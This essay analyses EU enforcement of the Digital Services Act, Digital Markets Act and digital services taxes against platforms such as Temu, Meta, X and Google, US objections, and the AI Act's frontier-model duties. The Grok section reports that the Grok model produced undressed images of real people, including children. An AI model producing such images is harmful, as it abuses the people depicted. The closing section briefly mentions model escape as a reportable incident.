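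The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October. The company has four months to carry it out, with an independent external audit, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. Three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission accused Temu of separately breaching Article 35, the duty to reduce risks. These newer findings are more specific. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu punishes individual shops, so a trader who loses one can keep selling through others. Temu also asks for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, often doesn't check the reports it gets, and has not hired enough moderators to keep up with the growth in listings. Temu can still contest these findings.

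The AliExpress decision in July went further than the first Temu decision because it covered both the assessment and the measures. The Commission said that AliExpress had never properly examined whether it had enough staff and resources to monitor illegal products. It also said that the company had overstated how well its systems found and removed them, and had neglected the chance that its own recommendations and advertising made illegal goods more visible. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that investigators found counterfeits, unsafe toys and potentially dangerous cosmetics still on sale after someone had flagged them. This is a different kind of evidence from a laboratory test, because flagged products that remain on sale count against a company's claim that its removal system works.

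AliExpress had reached a settlement with the Commission in June 2025 on recommendations, advertising and the identification of traders. The Commission still fined the company because the settlement did not cover everything and, in the Commission's view, lacked measurable targets and outside verification. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it ignored "significant, proactive enhancements". The Commission said it had taken the early stage of DSA enforcement into account when setting the amount, so later fines could be higher. AliExpress had to submit its action plan by 20 October, which puts the Commission's final decision on the plan at around 20 December.

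Both cases suggest that self-assessment needs outside scrutiny to work. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, reported in July 2026 that outside groups consistently found risks that platforms' own assessments had missed. A regulator relying only on the companies' reports would have learned much less about the chargers and toys.

### Meta

Meta has received more preliminary findings than any other American company, and all of them came after the US campaign against the DSA began in early 2025.

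The case that Meta settled on 30 November 2026 concerned procedures for users. The DSA requires platforms to provide an easy way to report illegal content and to contest moderation decisions. Reporting content on Facebook or Instagram took 11 to 20 clicks, which Meta has promised to cut to two. According to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, Meta will also fill in some details automatically, offer common categories of illegal content instead of asking for a legal explanation, and stop urging people to consult a lawyer first. Users who appeal a decision will be able to explain their reasons in a text box and attach up to three files. Meta has four months to make all these changes.

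The EU legislature required only that reporting be easy. The two-click limit came from talks between the regulator and Meta, and anyone with a phone can check whether Meta meets it. Compliance with the AliExpress settlement is harder to check because that settlement has no such figure. But the two-click limit binds only Meta, so another platform could still argue that three clicks are easy enough.

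The settlement was also relatively easy to defend against the censorship charge because half of it helps people whose posts Meta has removed, while the other half makes it easier to have illegal posts removed. Virkkunen cited both benefits, saying that people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to report illegal content "or defend their freedom of expression online", according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. Meta described the talks as constructive.

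The findings of 10 July 2026 are harder to settle because they concern the design on which Meta's business depends. The Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations as addictive, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). Meta disputes the allegations. No other law sets how many minutes of scrolling count as addiction, so the Commission can't use the method it used on Temu. It would have to show from research, usage data or Meta's documents that the features harm people and that Meta did too little about it.

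American authorities have objected to the same features. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by a majority of US states, which accused it of deliberately hooking children and concealing internal research on the harm. The US government would find it awkward to call a European fine for this conduct an attack on American values, though it could still object to the cost or to a foreign authority collecting the money.

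On 3 December, three days after the settlement, the Commission accused Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. It said millions of these advertisements had been shown billions of times in total in the EU. Some used AI to imitate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment, and people who clicked usually reached a fraudulent website. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities and make it easier to report many suspected scams at once.

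Part of the evidence came from Meta's own risk assessments. The first four annual assessments all identified the danger, which remained largely unchanged, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). When a company reports the same problem every year, the regulator has a reason to ask whether its measures work. But using those reports as evidence also gives other companies a reason to write vaguer ones. Meta firmly rejected the findings and told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, that it had removed 16 million accounts tied to scams and 159 million advertisements in the past year. Both sets of figures can be true, because Meta counted what it removed and the Commission counted what people still saw.

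Meta's possible fine is far larger than any the Commission has imposed. Meta's revenue in 2025 was above $200 billion, so the 6% limit would exceed $12 billion. The three DSA fines so far total less than a tenth of that.

### X, Grok and the political cases

The Commission opened its first formal DSA case, against X, in December 2023. The fine two years later settled only part of the case. The Commission is still investigating how X handles illegal content, including terrorist material, how its reporting tools work, and whether it has done enough to counter manipulated information. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve documents and asked for access to some of its technical interfaces. A year later it widened the inquiry to cover X's move to a recommendation system based on Grok. After almost three years, it has issued no preliminary findings on any of these subjects.

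The separate Grok investigation began on 26 January 2026. X users had discovered that Grok would undress real people, some of them children, in uploaded photographs. The surge in these images began on 31 December 2025, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

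The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risk of such images. It is also investigating whether X submitted a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The second breach would be easier to prove because it depends mainly on whether X sent the report, although X could argue that the new features had no "critical impact" on its risks and so did not require one.

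None of X's three published reports mentions Grok, and one calls the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She argues that X had to cover Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. If she is wrong, a platform could avoid assessing a dangerous feature by treating it as a separate product. Vergnolle sees the case as a test of the whole system because child abuse images are indisputably illegal. If the Commission can't enforce the law here, she doubts that it can do so for disinformation.

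It is too early to call the Grok case a failure. By 3 December, ten months after it opened, it had produced no preliminary findings, but these took nine months in the Temu case and 15 in the AliExpress case.

The investigations closest to political speech have all gone longer without findings. They concern X's handling of manipulated information, TikTok's conduct around elections, and Meta's handling of disinformation and the visibility it gives political content. The Meta inquiry also covers the company's closure of CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders had used to follow public debate during elections. The TikTok case opened in December 2024, after Romania's presidential election, and the Meta cases opened in April 2024.

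### Why no American company has been fined over its risk assessment

The lack of a fine over Meta's risk assessments by December 2026 is little evidence of whether the Commission is afraid to impose one, because earlier cases took longer to decide. The Commission fined Temu ten months after its preliminary findings, AliExpress after 13 months and X after almost 17. The earliest finding on Meta's risk assessments, about children under 13, dates from 29 April 2026. At the same speed, a decision would come between late February and late September 2027.

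Timing is weaker evidence in the political cases. Findings took 31 months for Meta's scam advertisements and more than 32 for TikTok's "rabbit holes", the feeds that keep showing people more of whatever held their attention, so the delay over Meta's political content is not yet unusual. But X's inquiry is older than any that has produced findings, and the AliExpress case, which opened three months later, has already ended in a fine.

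The difficulty of proof explains these delays better. When the Commission announced its findings on TikTok's recommendations in November, a reporter asked how the rabbit holes they create contribute to radicalisation. An official replied that the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence of why the Commission chose one risk over another, although the official was anonymous and had good reason to prefer this explanation to a political one. The Commission similarly tells critics who find it too slow that its decisions must survive in court. Losing a case about election content would also do the Commission more damage than losing one about chargers.

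The Commission's priorities also favour child protection and product safety. Both are popular in Europe, and Virkkunen regularly presents enforcement in those terms. The Chinese retailers became a target of EU trade policy in 2026 as well, and a €3 customs charge on cheap parcels from China took effect on 1 July, between the two fines. Political hostility to these companies may have helped the cases proceed, even if the evidence would have justified fines anyway.

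The effect of US pressure is harder to detect. The Commission issued its preliminary findings on Meta in December, less than two weeks after reports that Washington was preparing trade investigations, which suggests that threats don't stop cases against American companies altogether. But preliminary findings impose no fine, and the Commission can soften or drop them later.

The Commission has accused TikTok, a Chinese company, five times without fining it, which suggests that US objections alone don't determine who gets fined. The case on TikTok's conduct around elections has been open for two years, so the Commission's caution about political speech extends to non-American firms. US pressure could still partly explain this caution, since a decision about election content would support the accusation of censorship whoever owned the platform.

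Amazon is a more telling comparison because it also hosts outside traders, and test purchases would work just as well there. It reports 181 million monthly users in the EU for its shop, compared with 104 million for AliExpress and 75 million for Temu in the Commission's list. Yet by July 2026 the Commission had not opened proceedings against Amazon, and the last request for information it had listed for the company was from July 2024. Amazon's products may be safer, or its assessments better, but the Commission has published no evidence of either. Without such evidence, ease of proof can't explain the difference in enforcement.

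The Commission's handling of the X fine also suggests nervousness. It announced its first DSA fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon, and neither its president nor its vice-president appeared to defend it. When EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, asked for the decision, officials refused, partly because publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. The House Judiciary Committee published it instead. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026), of EU DisinfoLab, thinks that the text would have helped the Commission rebut the censorship charge. He shows that the Commission was timid in public, but not that it reduced the fine or narrowed the case.

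Outsiders are unlikely to settle the matter from public documents. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the Commission keeps the evidence from its investigations confidential by default, including its requests for information. On 30 November the Commission closed two parts of the Meta investigation, saying that the conditions for continuing were not met. That could mean that Meta had done nothing wrong, that the evidence was weak, or that the Commission preferred to concentrate on stronger claims. The five requests to YouTube are just as hard to interpret. Google may have answered them satisfactorily, or an official may have decided that it was a bad time to open a case.

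## Are precise rules attacked less?

X is the only American company the Commission has fined under the DSA. The fine was for misleading badges, a poor advertising archive and X's treatment of researchers, and the Commission did not have to judge what anyone had posted to find these breaches. US officials still called the fine censorship, which counts against the idea that precise rules are harder to attack.

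There is a plausible reason to expect precise rules to be attacked less. To argue convincingly that a rule is censorship, a critic has to point to an official, or a company afraid of an official, deciding which speech is acceptable. A duty to reduce harm to "civic discourse" involves many such decisions, while a duty to file a report by a certain date involves none, because officials only have to check whether it arrived on time. Even loosely worded technical rules might be safer, because they have little to do with speech.

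If precision protects a rule, critics should attack precise rules less than vague ones on the same subject, or at least not call them censorship. If the subject matters instead, even a vague rule about competition or engineering should escape that charge.

### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the classic account of this choice, Harvard economist and law professor Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is settled before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because legislators set it before anyone drives, whereas a requirement to drive at a "reasonable" speed is a standard because a judge decides what was reasonable afterwards.

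Rules therefore cost more to write than standards, because someone has to work out the right limit in advance, but they cost less to use. Under a standard, every driver has to guess what a court will say, and every court has to think the question through. Suppose a legislature spends €5 million working out exactly what an advertising archive must do, and this saves €250,000 in legal advice and argument each time the duty applies. The rule pays for itself after 20 applications, but would waste money if the situation arose only twice. Kaplow's analysis therefore favours rules for conduct that recurs in much the same form, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied. A precedent can make a standard less expensive to use, because the first decision shows everyone else part of what the standard means.

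Kaplow was writing about cost, but his point about timing also applies to foreign governments. Opponents of a rule have to do most of their fighting while legislators are drafting it, because later they can argue only about the facts and borderline cases. Opponents of a standard can wait, since its meaning stays open until someone enforces it, and they can then dispute that meaning again in each case.

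Precision is also different from simplicity. A rule can have a dozen exact conditions, and a company can dispute each of them.

### The three duties X broke

Article 25 of the DSA, the vaguest of the three duties, bans platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. It does not mention checkmarks. The DSA also does not require platforms to verify anyone's identity, as the Polish communications regulator, UKE, points out in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025).

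Twitter (now X) introduced the checkmark in 2009 to show that it had confirmed who was behind an account. After Musk bought the company in 2022, it started selling the mark to subscribers with little change in how it looked. The Commission argued that people would still read the mark as proof of identity. According to Fabbri, the Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing an application. A user needed three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what the mark now meant.

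Article 39 is much more specific. A very large platform must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows, and each one must stay there for a year after it last appears. The archive must record who paid for an advertisement and which groups it targeted. People must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once, and other software must be able to request the data directly through an application programming interface (API).

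X required users to select one country, one advertiser and a period, so nobody could find an advertiser they did not already know about. The search tool then checked for updates 100 times, at two seconds each, so every report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds even if it was empty. The API returned an error message. French researchers found that the archive held only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of users.

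Some of these failures were clear breaches. Whether an API works is a yes-or-no question, and an archive that loses an advertisement when the advertiser deletes the post has not kept it for a year. But the law sets no maximum waiting time, so the Commission still had to judge that 200 seconds was too long.

The duty in Article 40(12) falls somewhere between the other two in precision. Platforms must give researchers access to data already public on the service, provided the researchers are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study systemic risks in the EU. Platforms must do this "without undue delay", which requires judgement. In the first months X offered only a commercial API costing up to $5,000 and an e-mail address it had not publicised. It approved nobody before 26 January 2024, and by May it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected some researchers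 only because they worked outside the EU, even though they were studying risks inside it.

The amount of argument over each duty does not match its precision. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) devotes about 26 pages to the checkmarks, 31 to the archive and 70 to the researchers, so the vaguest duty took the fewest pages. Page counts are a crude measure, though, and the dispute over researchers involved more facts. X disputed the conditions on researchers one by one, including where they had to be based, whether they had to belong to a research organisation and what counted as an eligible use of the data. It also complained of too little guidance on all three duties, even the archive.

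### What US officials attacked

Vance made the censorship charge before the Commission had announced any fine. On 4 December 2025 he wrote of "rumors swirling" that X would be fined hundreds of millions of dollars "for not engaging in censorship" (Dezenski, 2025, *Vance Warns EU Against Fining X Over Free Speech*). The Commission had named the three suspected breaches 17 months earlier, and none was a failure to remove posts.

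US officials who objected to the fine made quite different complaints. After the announcement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "the days of censoring Americans online are over". Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, accused Europe of fining an American company for being successful, according to Axios' *Trump allies back Elon Musk's X* (2025). His statement did not mention speech. Five days later Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, made a complaint that matched his job. He said the trade deal of July 2025 contained language about "no discrimination against US digital actors", as Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reports.

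The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* (2026) reports the Commission's reply that the DSA has "nothing to do with censorship". Criticism from the House Judiciary Committee's Republicans is the most useful for testing whether precise rules are attacked less, because they went through the breaches one at a time. Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reports that when they published the decision in January 2026, they called it a "secret 183-page censorship order". They also highlighted the €45 million of the fine imposed for the checkmarks, and mocked the Commission for using a Donald Duck parody account as an example.

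They treated the other two breaches differently. They dismissed the faults in the advertising archive as minor technicalities, such as supplying results in a spreadsheet. On data access, they said X was being punished for not giving enough data to "pro-censorship pseudoscientists". Jackson and Szóka (2026) quote and answer these attacks in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*.

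This is the best evidence in the X case that the content of a rule affects the charge made against it. The committee complained of pettiness over the most precise of the three duties. It called the duty to researchers censorship, because it believes that such researchers help governments suppress conservative speech. But it mostly ridiculed the duty on deceptive design, even though that duty was the vaguest. Closeness to speech explains this pattern better than precision does. Still, the committee called the whole decision a censorship order.

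Jackson and Szóka, who runs the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, have a strong answer on the checkmarks. They argue that X would probably have lost a deception case under American law too. The Federal Trade Commission expects companies to disclose clearly any fact people need to avoid being misled. X could have told all its users plainly that the checkmark no longer proved identity, but it never did.

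Their wider claim, that the Commission's enforcement has to ignore content, fits these three duties better than the DSA as a whole, because legal scholars still disagree about whether the risk duties can reach lawful posts. The data duty is also connected to the risk duties. When the Commission accepted X's plan to open up its data, it said the changes would help outsiders "monitor X's systemic risks" (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Those risks include harm to civic discourse, so a critic can object that a fairly precise duty on data provides the evidence for enforcing a vague duty on speech. That gives opponents of the DSA a coherent reason to dislike its transparency rules, although it does not make the fine censorship.

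### What X agreed to change

X addressed the checkmark breach by calling the checkmarks "premium" instead of "verified", according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. The other two breaches needed an action plan, which the Commission accepted in mid-July 2026. X promised an advertising archive with better search, faster responses and an API. It also promised to screen researchers' applications faster, give them data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect data from public pages with their own software.

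X has six months to make these changes, until about mid-January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit, so it is too early to say that X has complied with the two more precise duties. X acted sooner on the vague duty, probably because a new label costs almost nothing, while giving outsiders useful data can help them criticise the company.

The European Board for Digital Services had advised that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. It may have been making a concession to Washington or a practical decision to get the changes started. The Commission fined Google a week later, so it was not avoiding every confrontation with an American company.

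X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, arguing that the Commission violated its right to due process. ADF International, the legal advocacy group backing the appeal, makes a broader claim, calling the DSA an "EU censorship law" in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). The US Justice Department instead emphasizes jurisdiction.

TikTok's case under Article 39 ended in a quiet settlement, although the same wording led to a diplomatic dispute over X. On the day the Commission fined X, it accepted TikTok's binding commitments on the same duty. TikTok promised to show each advertisement in full, including its links, and to update the archive more quickly, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Agence Europe's *European Commission accepts TikTok’s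 commitments on transparency of its advertising repository* reports that a senior official said the main goal was "to see platforms comply", not to impose fines at all costs.

### The Google fine and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a better test of subject matter because it regulates competition. It lists what the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, must and must not do. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for two breaches, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Of that, €460 million was for favouring Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results in its search engine, and €430 million was for restricting what app developers on Google Play could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

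These duties are more specific than a duty to manage systemic risk, but they still leave room for judgement. For example, Google must rank services on "fair" conditions. It may also charge developers a fee for bringing them a new customer. The law doesn't specify an amount or a duration for this fee, but the Commission decided that Google's fees were too high and lasted too long.

The US reaction was fierce, and it was about money. Greer accused the EU of an "increasingly aggressive approach targeting U.S. technology firms" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He said two other recent actions against Google under the DMA amounted to forced technology transfer, and that the EU's fines on the company totaled more than 2% of the EU's budget. In a post the next day, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, said the penalties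 "will be entirely reversed", and promised a trade investigation and "a substantial TARIFF", according to CBS News. Neither Greer's statement nor the parts of Trump's post that CBS News quotes mention censorship.

Trump and Greer had also both objected to the X fine. Trump complained of censorship over the X fine and robbery over the Google fine, while Greer complained both times that American companies were treated unfairly. The competition rule therefore avoided the censorship accusation but not the trade complaint, which came with the more direct threat. This may be partly because Google's fine was more than seven times X's and followed earlier penalties on Apple and Meta.

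Americans were attacking the DMA well before this fine. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), published in June by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues for a trade investigation into the law itself. It also quotes Greer saying in April that Washington and the Commission were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever".

Google itself objected that the DMA makes its products worse. *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* (McNeil, 2026) reports that Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the fine "product degradation" and said the law forces the company to remove useful search features and weaken safety protections on Google Play. Yet before the decision, Google had already begun testing new search results and had given developers new terms. The Commission described both as progress, though it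 had not finished assessing them. Like X, Google attacked the rule in public while moving towards compliance. The fine was about 0.25% of its parent company's 2025 revenue, so the threat of further payments of up to 5% of turnover probably mattered more.

A competition case that had nothing to do with speech is also a clearer sign of US pressure than anything in the DSA's record. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly held back a fine on Google because the EU was waiting for Washington to cut tariffs on cars. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had questioned the decision, according to Reuters, cited by The Hill. The Commission imposed the fine later that week.

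### Digital services taxes

Digital services taxes are more precise than any of these rules and have even less to do with speech. They take a fixed percentage of the revenue that large technology companies earn from users in a country. Canada's tax was 3% of Canadian digital revenue above C$20 million a year, for groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million. Applying it still requires working out which revenue comes from Canadian users, but not judging whether a company behaved reasonably.

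These taxes were among the most precise rules, but that did not protect them from attack. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would rescind the tax. The talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump still raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, citing other grievances.

Britain kept its 2% digital services tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the US, and France also kept its 3% tax that year. Both taxes had survived an earlier US attack. During Trump's first term, the US government opened Section 301 investigations into several countries' digital services taxes and found that they discriminated against American companies. In 2021 the Biden administration announced tariffs on Britain, Italy, Spain, Austria and others, immediately suspended them, and later dropped them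 as part of an international tax agreement.

Drafting explains little of the difference between Canada and Britain. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, a far larger share than Britain does. Canada's tax was also new, and its first payment would have covered several years. Britain had been collecting its tax since 2020 and would have lost an established source of income by repealing it.

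The pressure continued in August 2025, when Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip sales for countries with "discriminatory" digital rules or taxes, as The Hill reports. That threat covered both exact tax rates and vague duties. In June 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

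Precision may even make retaliation easier. To retaliate under Section 301, the US government has to find that a foreign practice burdens or restricts American commerce, as CBS News explains. The burden of a tax is easy to calculate, and in 2021 American officials designed their tariffs to raise roughly as much as each country was expected to collect from American companies. Nobody can calculate the burden of a duty to assess risks to civic discourse in a comparable way.

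### Comparing the cases

The table rates how precise each case is and how closely it concerns speech. These ratings are judgements, and "none known" means only that no prominent US objection has been found. The table includes Germany's 2017 law on removing illegal posts because no DSA fine has yet concerned how a company handled speech.

| Case | Precision | Closeness to speech | Company's home state | Main US objection | Result |
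|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's checkmarks | Low | Medium | US | Censorship | X changed the label |
| X's advertising archive | High | Low | US | Censorship, pettiness | Changes due by January 2027 |
| X's data for researchers | Medium | Medium | US | Censorship | Changes due by January 2027 |
| TikTok's advertising archive | High | Low | China | None known | Binding commitments |
| Temu and AliExpress, unsafe products | Low | Low | China | None known | Fines |
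| Google, Digital Markets Act | Medium | Low | US | Discrimination, cost | Fine; Google began changes before it |
| Germany's law on illegal posts | Exact deadlines, vaguer test of illegality | High | Mostly US | Censorship | Platforms deleted doubtful posts |
| Canada's digital services tax | High | None | Mostly US | Discrimination | Canada gave it up |
| British and French digital services taxes | High | None | Mostly US | Discrimination | Both countries kept them |

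A useful comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Only four pairs come close, and each has a flaw:

- **X's checkmarks and X's archive** differ in precision but share a company, a law and a date. Most officials attacked the fine as a whole, so only the House committee's comments separate the two.
- **X's archive and TikTok's archive** differ in home state but fall under the same article. TikTok also agreed to settle, which would have made its case less controversial wherever it came from.
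- **The X fine and the Google fine** differ in subject but share a home state and a regulator. The Google fine was much larger, and the duties differed in precision as well.
- **Canada's tax and Britain's tax** differ in the country that imposed them. They show how much the host state's dependence matters, but they can't show the effect of precision because both taxes are precise.

None of the cases involves a vague engineering duty imposed on an American company, though many of the AI Act's duties for frontier developers are like this. The closest case is Google's, where the duty was moderately precise and had little to do with speech.

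Whether the US attacks a rule seems to depend mainly on the affected company's home country and the money involved. CBS News reported that Trump's July threat was a response to penalties on Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google. The Chinese company AliExpress was not among those named, although the Commission had fined it €550 million only four days earlier, more than four times what it had demanded from X. Governments defend their own companies, so precise wording is unlikely to prevent an attack on a rule that costs American companies a lot.

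What officials accuse a law of depends more on its subject than on its precision. They alleged censorship when a law was known for regulating speech, even if the particular duty barely affected speech. They criticized competition rules and taxes as discriminatory and costly. The speaker matters too, since Greer talked about trade in both cases.

Compliance follows a different pattern. X relabelled its checkmarks quickly under a vague duty and has taken longer to comply with more precise ones. Google changed its search results while attacking the law that required the change. In both cases, the company's costs and the fines it could still face explain its conduct better than Washington's statements do. Precision mainly helps outsiders check whether a company has done what it promised.

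### How much precision can still help

Precision can still help with audiences who are open to persuasion. The evidence against X was largely facts that outsiders could check, such as the 100 two-second pauses. Fabbri notes that researchers without confidential information could in principle reach the same results. The Commission has since published the decision, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*, so anyone can compare the censorship charge with the reasons for the fine. Szóka, who heads an American think tank, did so and still agreed with the Commission on the substance.

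The General Court is another such audience. It has to consider whether X broke the law, and a finding about a broken API is easier to defend in court than a theory about civic discourse. If the Commission wins, the precedent will make the next case easier to bring, as Kaplow's theory predicts. The House committee found nothing worse than pettiness in the archive case, which suggests that a law made up entirely of precise duties would be harder to call censorship.

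The DSA is not such a law, which weakens the argument for precision. Critics judged the archive duty by the other duties it is grouped with. It is in the same law as the duty on civic discourse, the same officials enforce both, and one fine covered breaches of very different kinds of duties. A legislature that adds a few exact rules to a vague law should not expect critics to judge those rules separately. Separate laws, or at least separate decisions for separate breaches, might protect exact rules better, but no case has tested this.

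The taxes are a more serious objection because they did stand alone. They were precise and had nothing to do with speech, yet they led the US government to break off trade talks with a close ally. Clear wording could not prevent this because the government understood the taxes and objected to the payments themselves.

A precise rule is also harder to enforce leniently. The Commission could accept X's plan over the Board's objections because the law lets it judge whether the measures are good enough. It could also compromise with Meta on how many clicks it should take to report a post. Canada had less discretion over its digital services tax, since a company either owes the 3% or doesn't. A host state under pressure may therefore have to abandon a precise rule publicly, while it could relax its enforcement of a vague duty with much less attention.

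## How the EU's frontier AI duties are written and which are most exposed

Some of the AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable models depend on a number or a date, while the central safety duties leave almost everything to judgement. Most of these duties have nothing to do with speech. The main exception is the duty to assess "harmful manipulation", which is therefore the most likely to be attacked as censorship. But so far, the objections on record from US officials and companies are mostly about cost, innovation and sovereignty.

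### The computation threshold and notification

Articles 51 and 52 determine which developers have the strictest duties, namely those whose models have "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

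A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

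Computation is an imperfect measure of danger, but it makes this duty almost a bright-line rule, which officials can enforce without reading anything a model writes. An American critic could still object to which developers the rule covers. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, cites an estimate that 12 developers have probably trained models above the threshold, of which seven are American and one is European. The Commission has much more discretion in designating other models, so a developer just below the threshold can't be certain that its model won't be designated.

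### Duties on every developer

Article 53 sets duties on documentation, copyright and training content for every general-purpose model. Developers must also give information to companies that build products on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows that an official can check much of this against a list, because two annexes set out the minimum contents of the documentation and the AI Office supplies a template for the summary of training content. Officials must still judge whether that summary is "sufficiently detailed".

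The copyright duty is more contentious. European copyright owners can opt their work out of text and data mining, and a developer's policy must explain how it will find and respect these opt-outs. A recital of the Act extends this to models trained outside the EU, so an American company that trains a model in Texas has to respect an opt-out that may have no force under American law. This is a legitimate sovereignty objection, but it is about copyright rather than speech.

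### How the Code of Practice turns Article 55 into steps

Article 55 places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, reduce the risks, report incidents "without undue delay" and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The article sets no numerical standard for meeting these duties.

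The detail is in the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out as ten commitments. The core of it is a cycle:

1. The developer writes a framework explaining how it will judge and reduce risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory, and the developer has to look for others.
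3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes.
5. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then repeat the assessment.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though the Office can allow up to 15 more business days. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months.

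The developer sets the acceptable level of risk. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable "tiers" of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a company might define tier 1 as exploiting known software flaws and tier 2 as finding new flaws and attacking a power grid without help. If tests put its new model in tier 1, and its framework accepts tier 1 with certain safeguards, the company can release the model with those safeguards. A competitor could set tier 2 much higher and release a more dangerous model under the same code. Both companies would have to justify their choices, and the AI Office could disagree, but neither would have exceeded a limit set by the code.

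As a partial check, outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and the amount of computation used. The Temu case supports them, since the Commission learned how bad the company's assessment was by testing products independently.

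Much of the Code also depends on the phrase "state of the art", which the glossary defines as research, governance and technology that go "beyond best practice", so a developer could match all its competitors and still fall short. This wording keeps the Code current without amendments in a field that changes within months, but it also makes complaints about legal uncertainty easy to support.

Developers who refuse to sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the legal text in euaiact.com's *Article 55*. A Commission official reportedly told platforms something similar about the election guidelines, that any departure had to be "equal or better". But the legislature wrote the condition for developers into the AI Act, while the one for platforms has to be inferred from notes of a private meeting.

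### Incident deadlines

The Code's most precise safety duty is the deadline for a first report after a serious incident.

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
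| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time runs from when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

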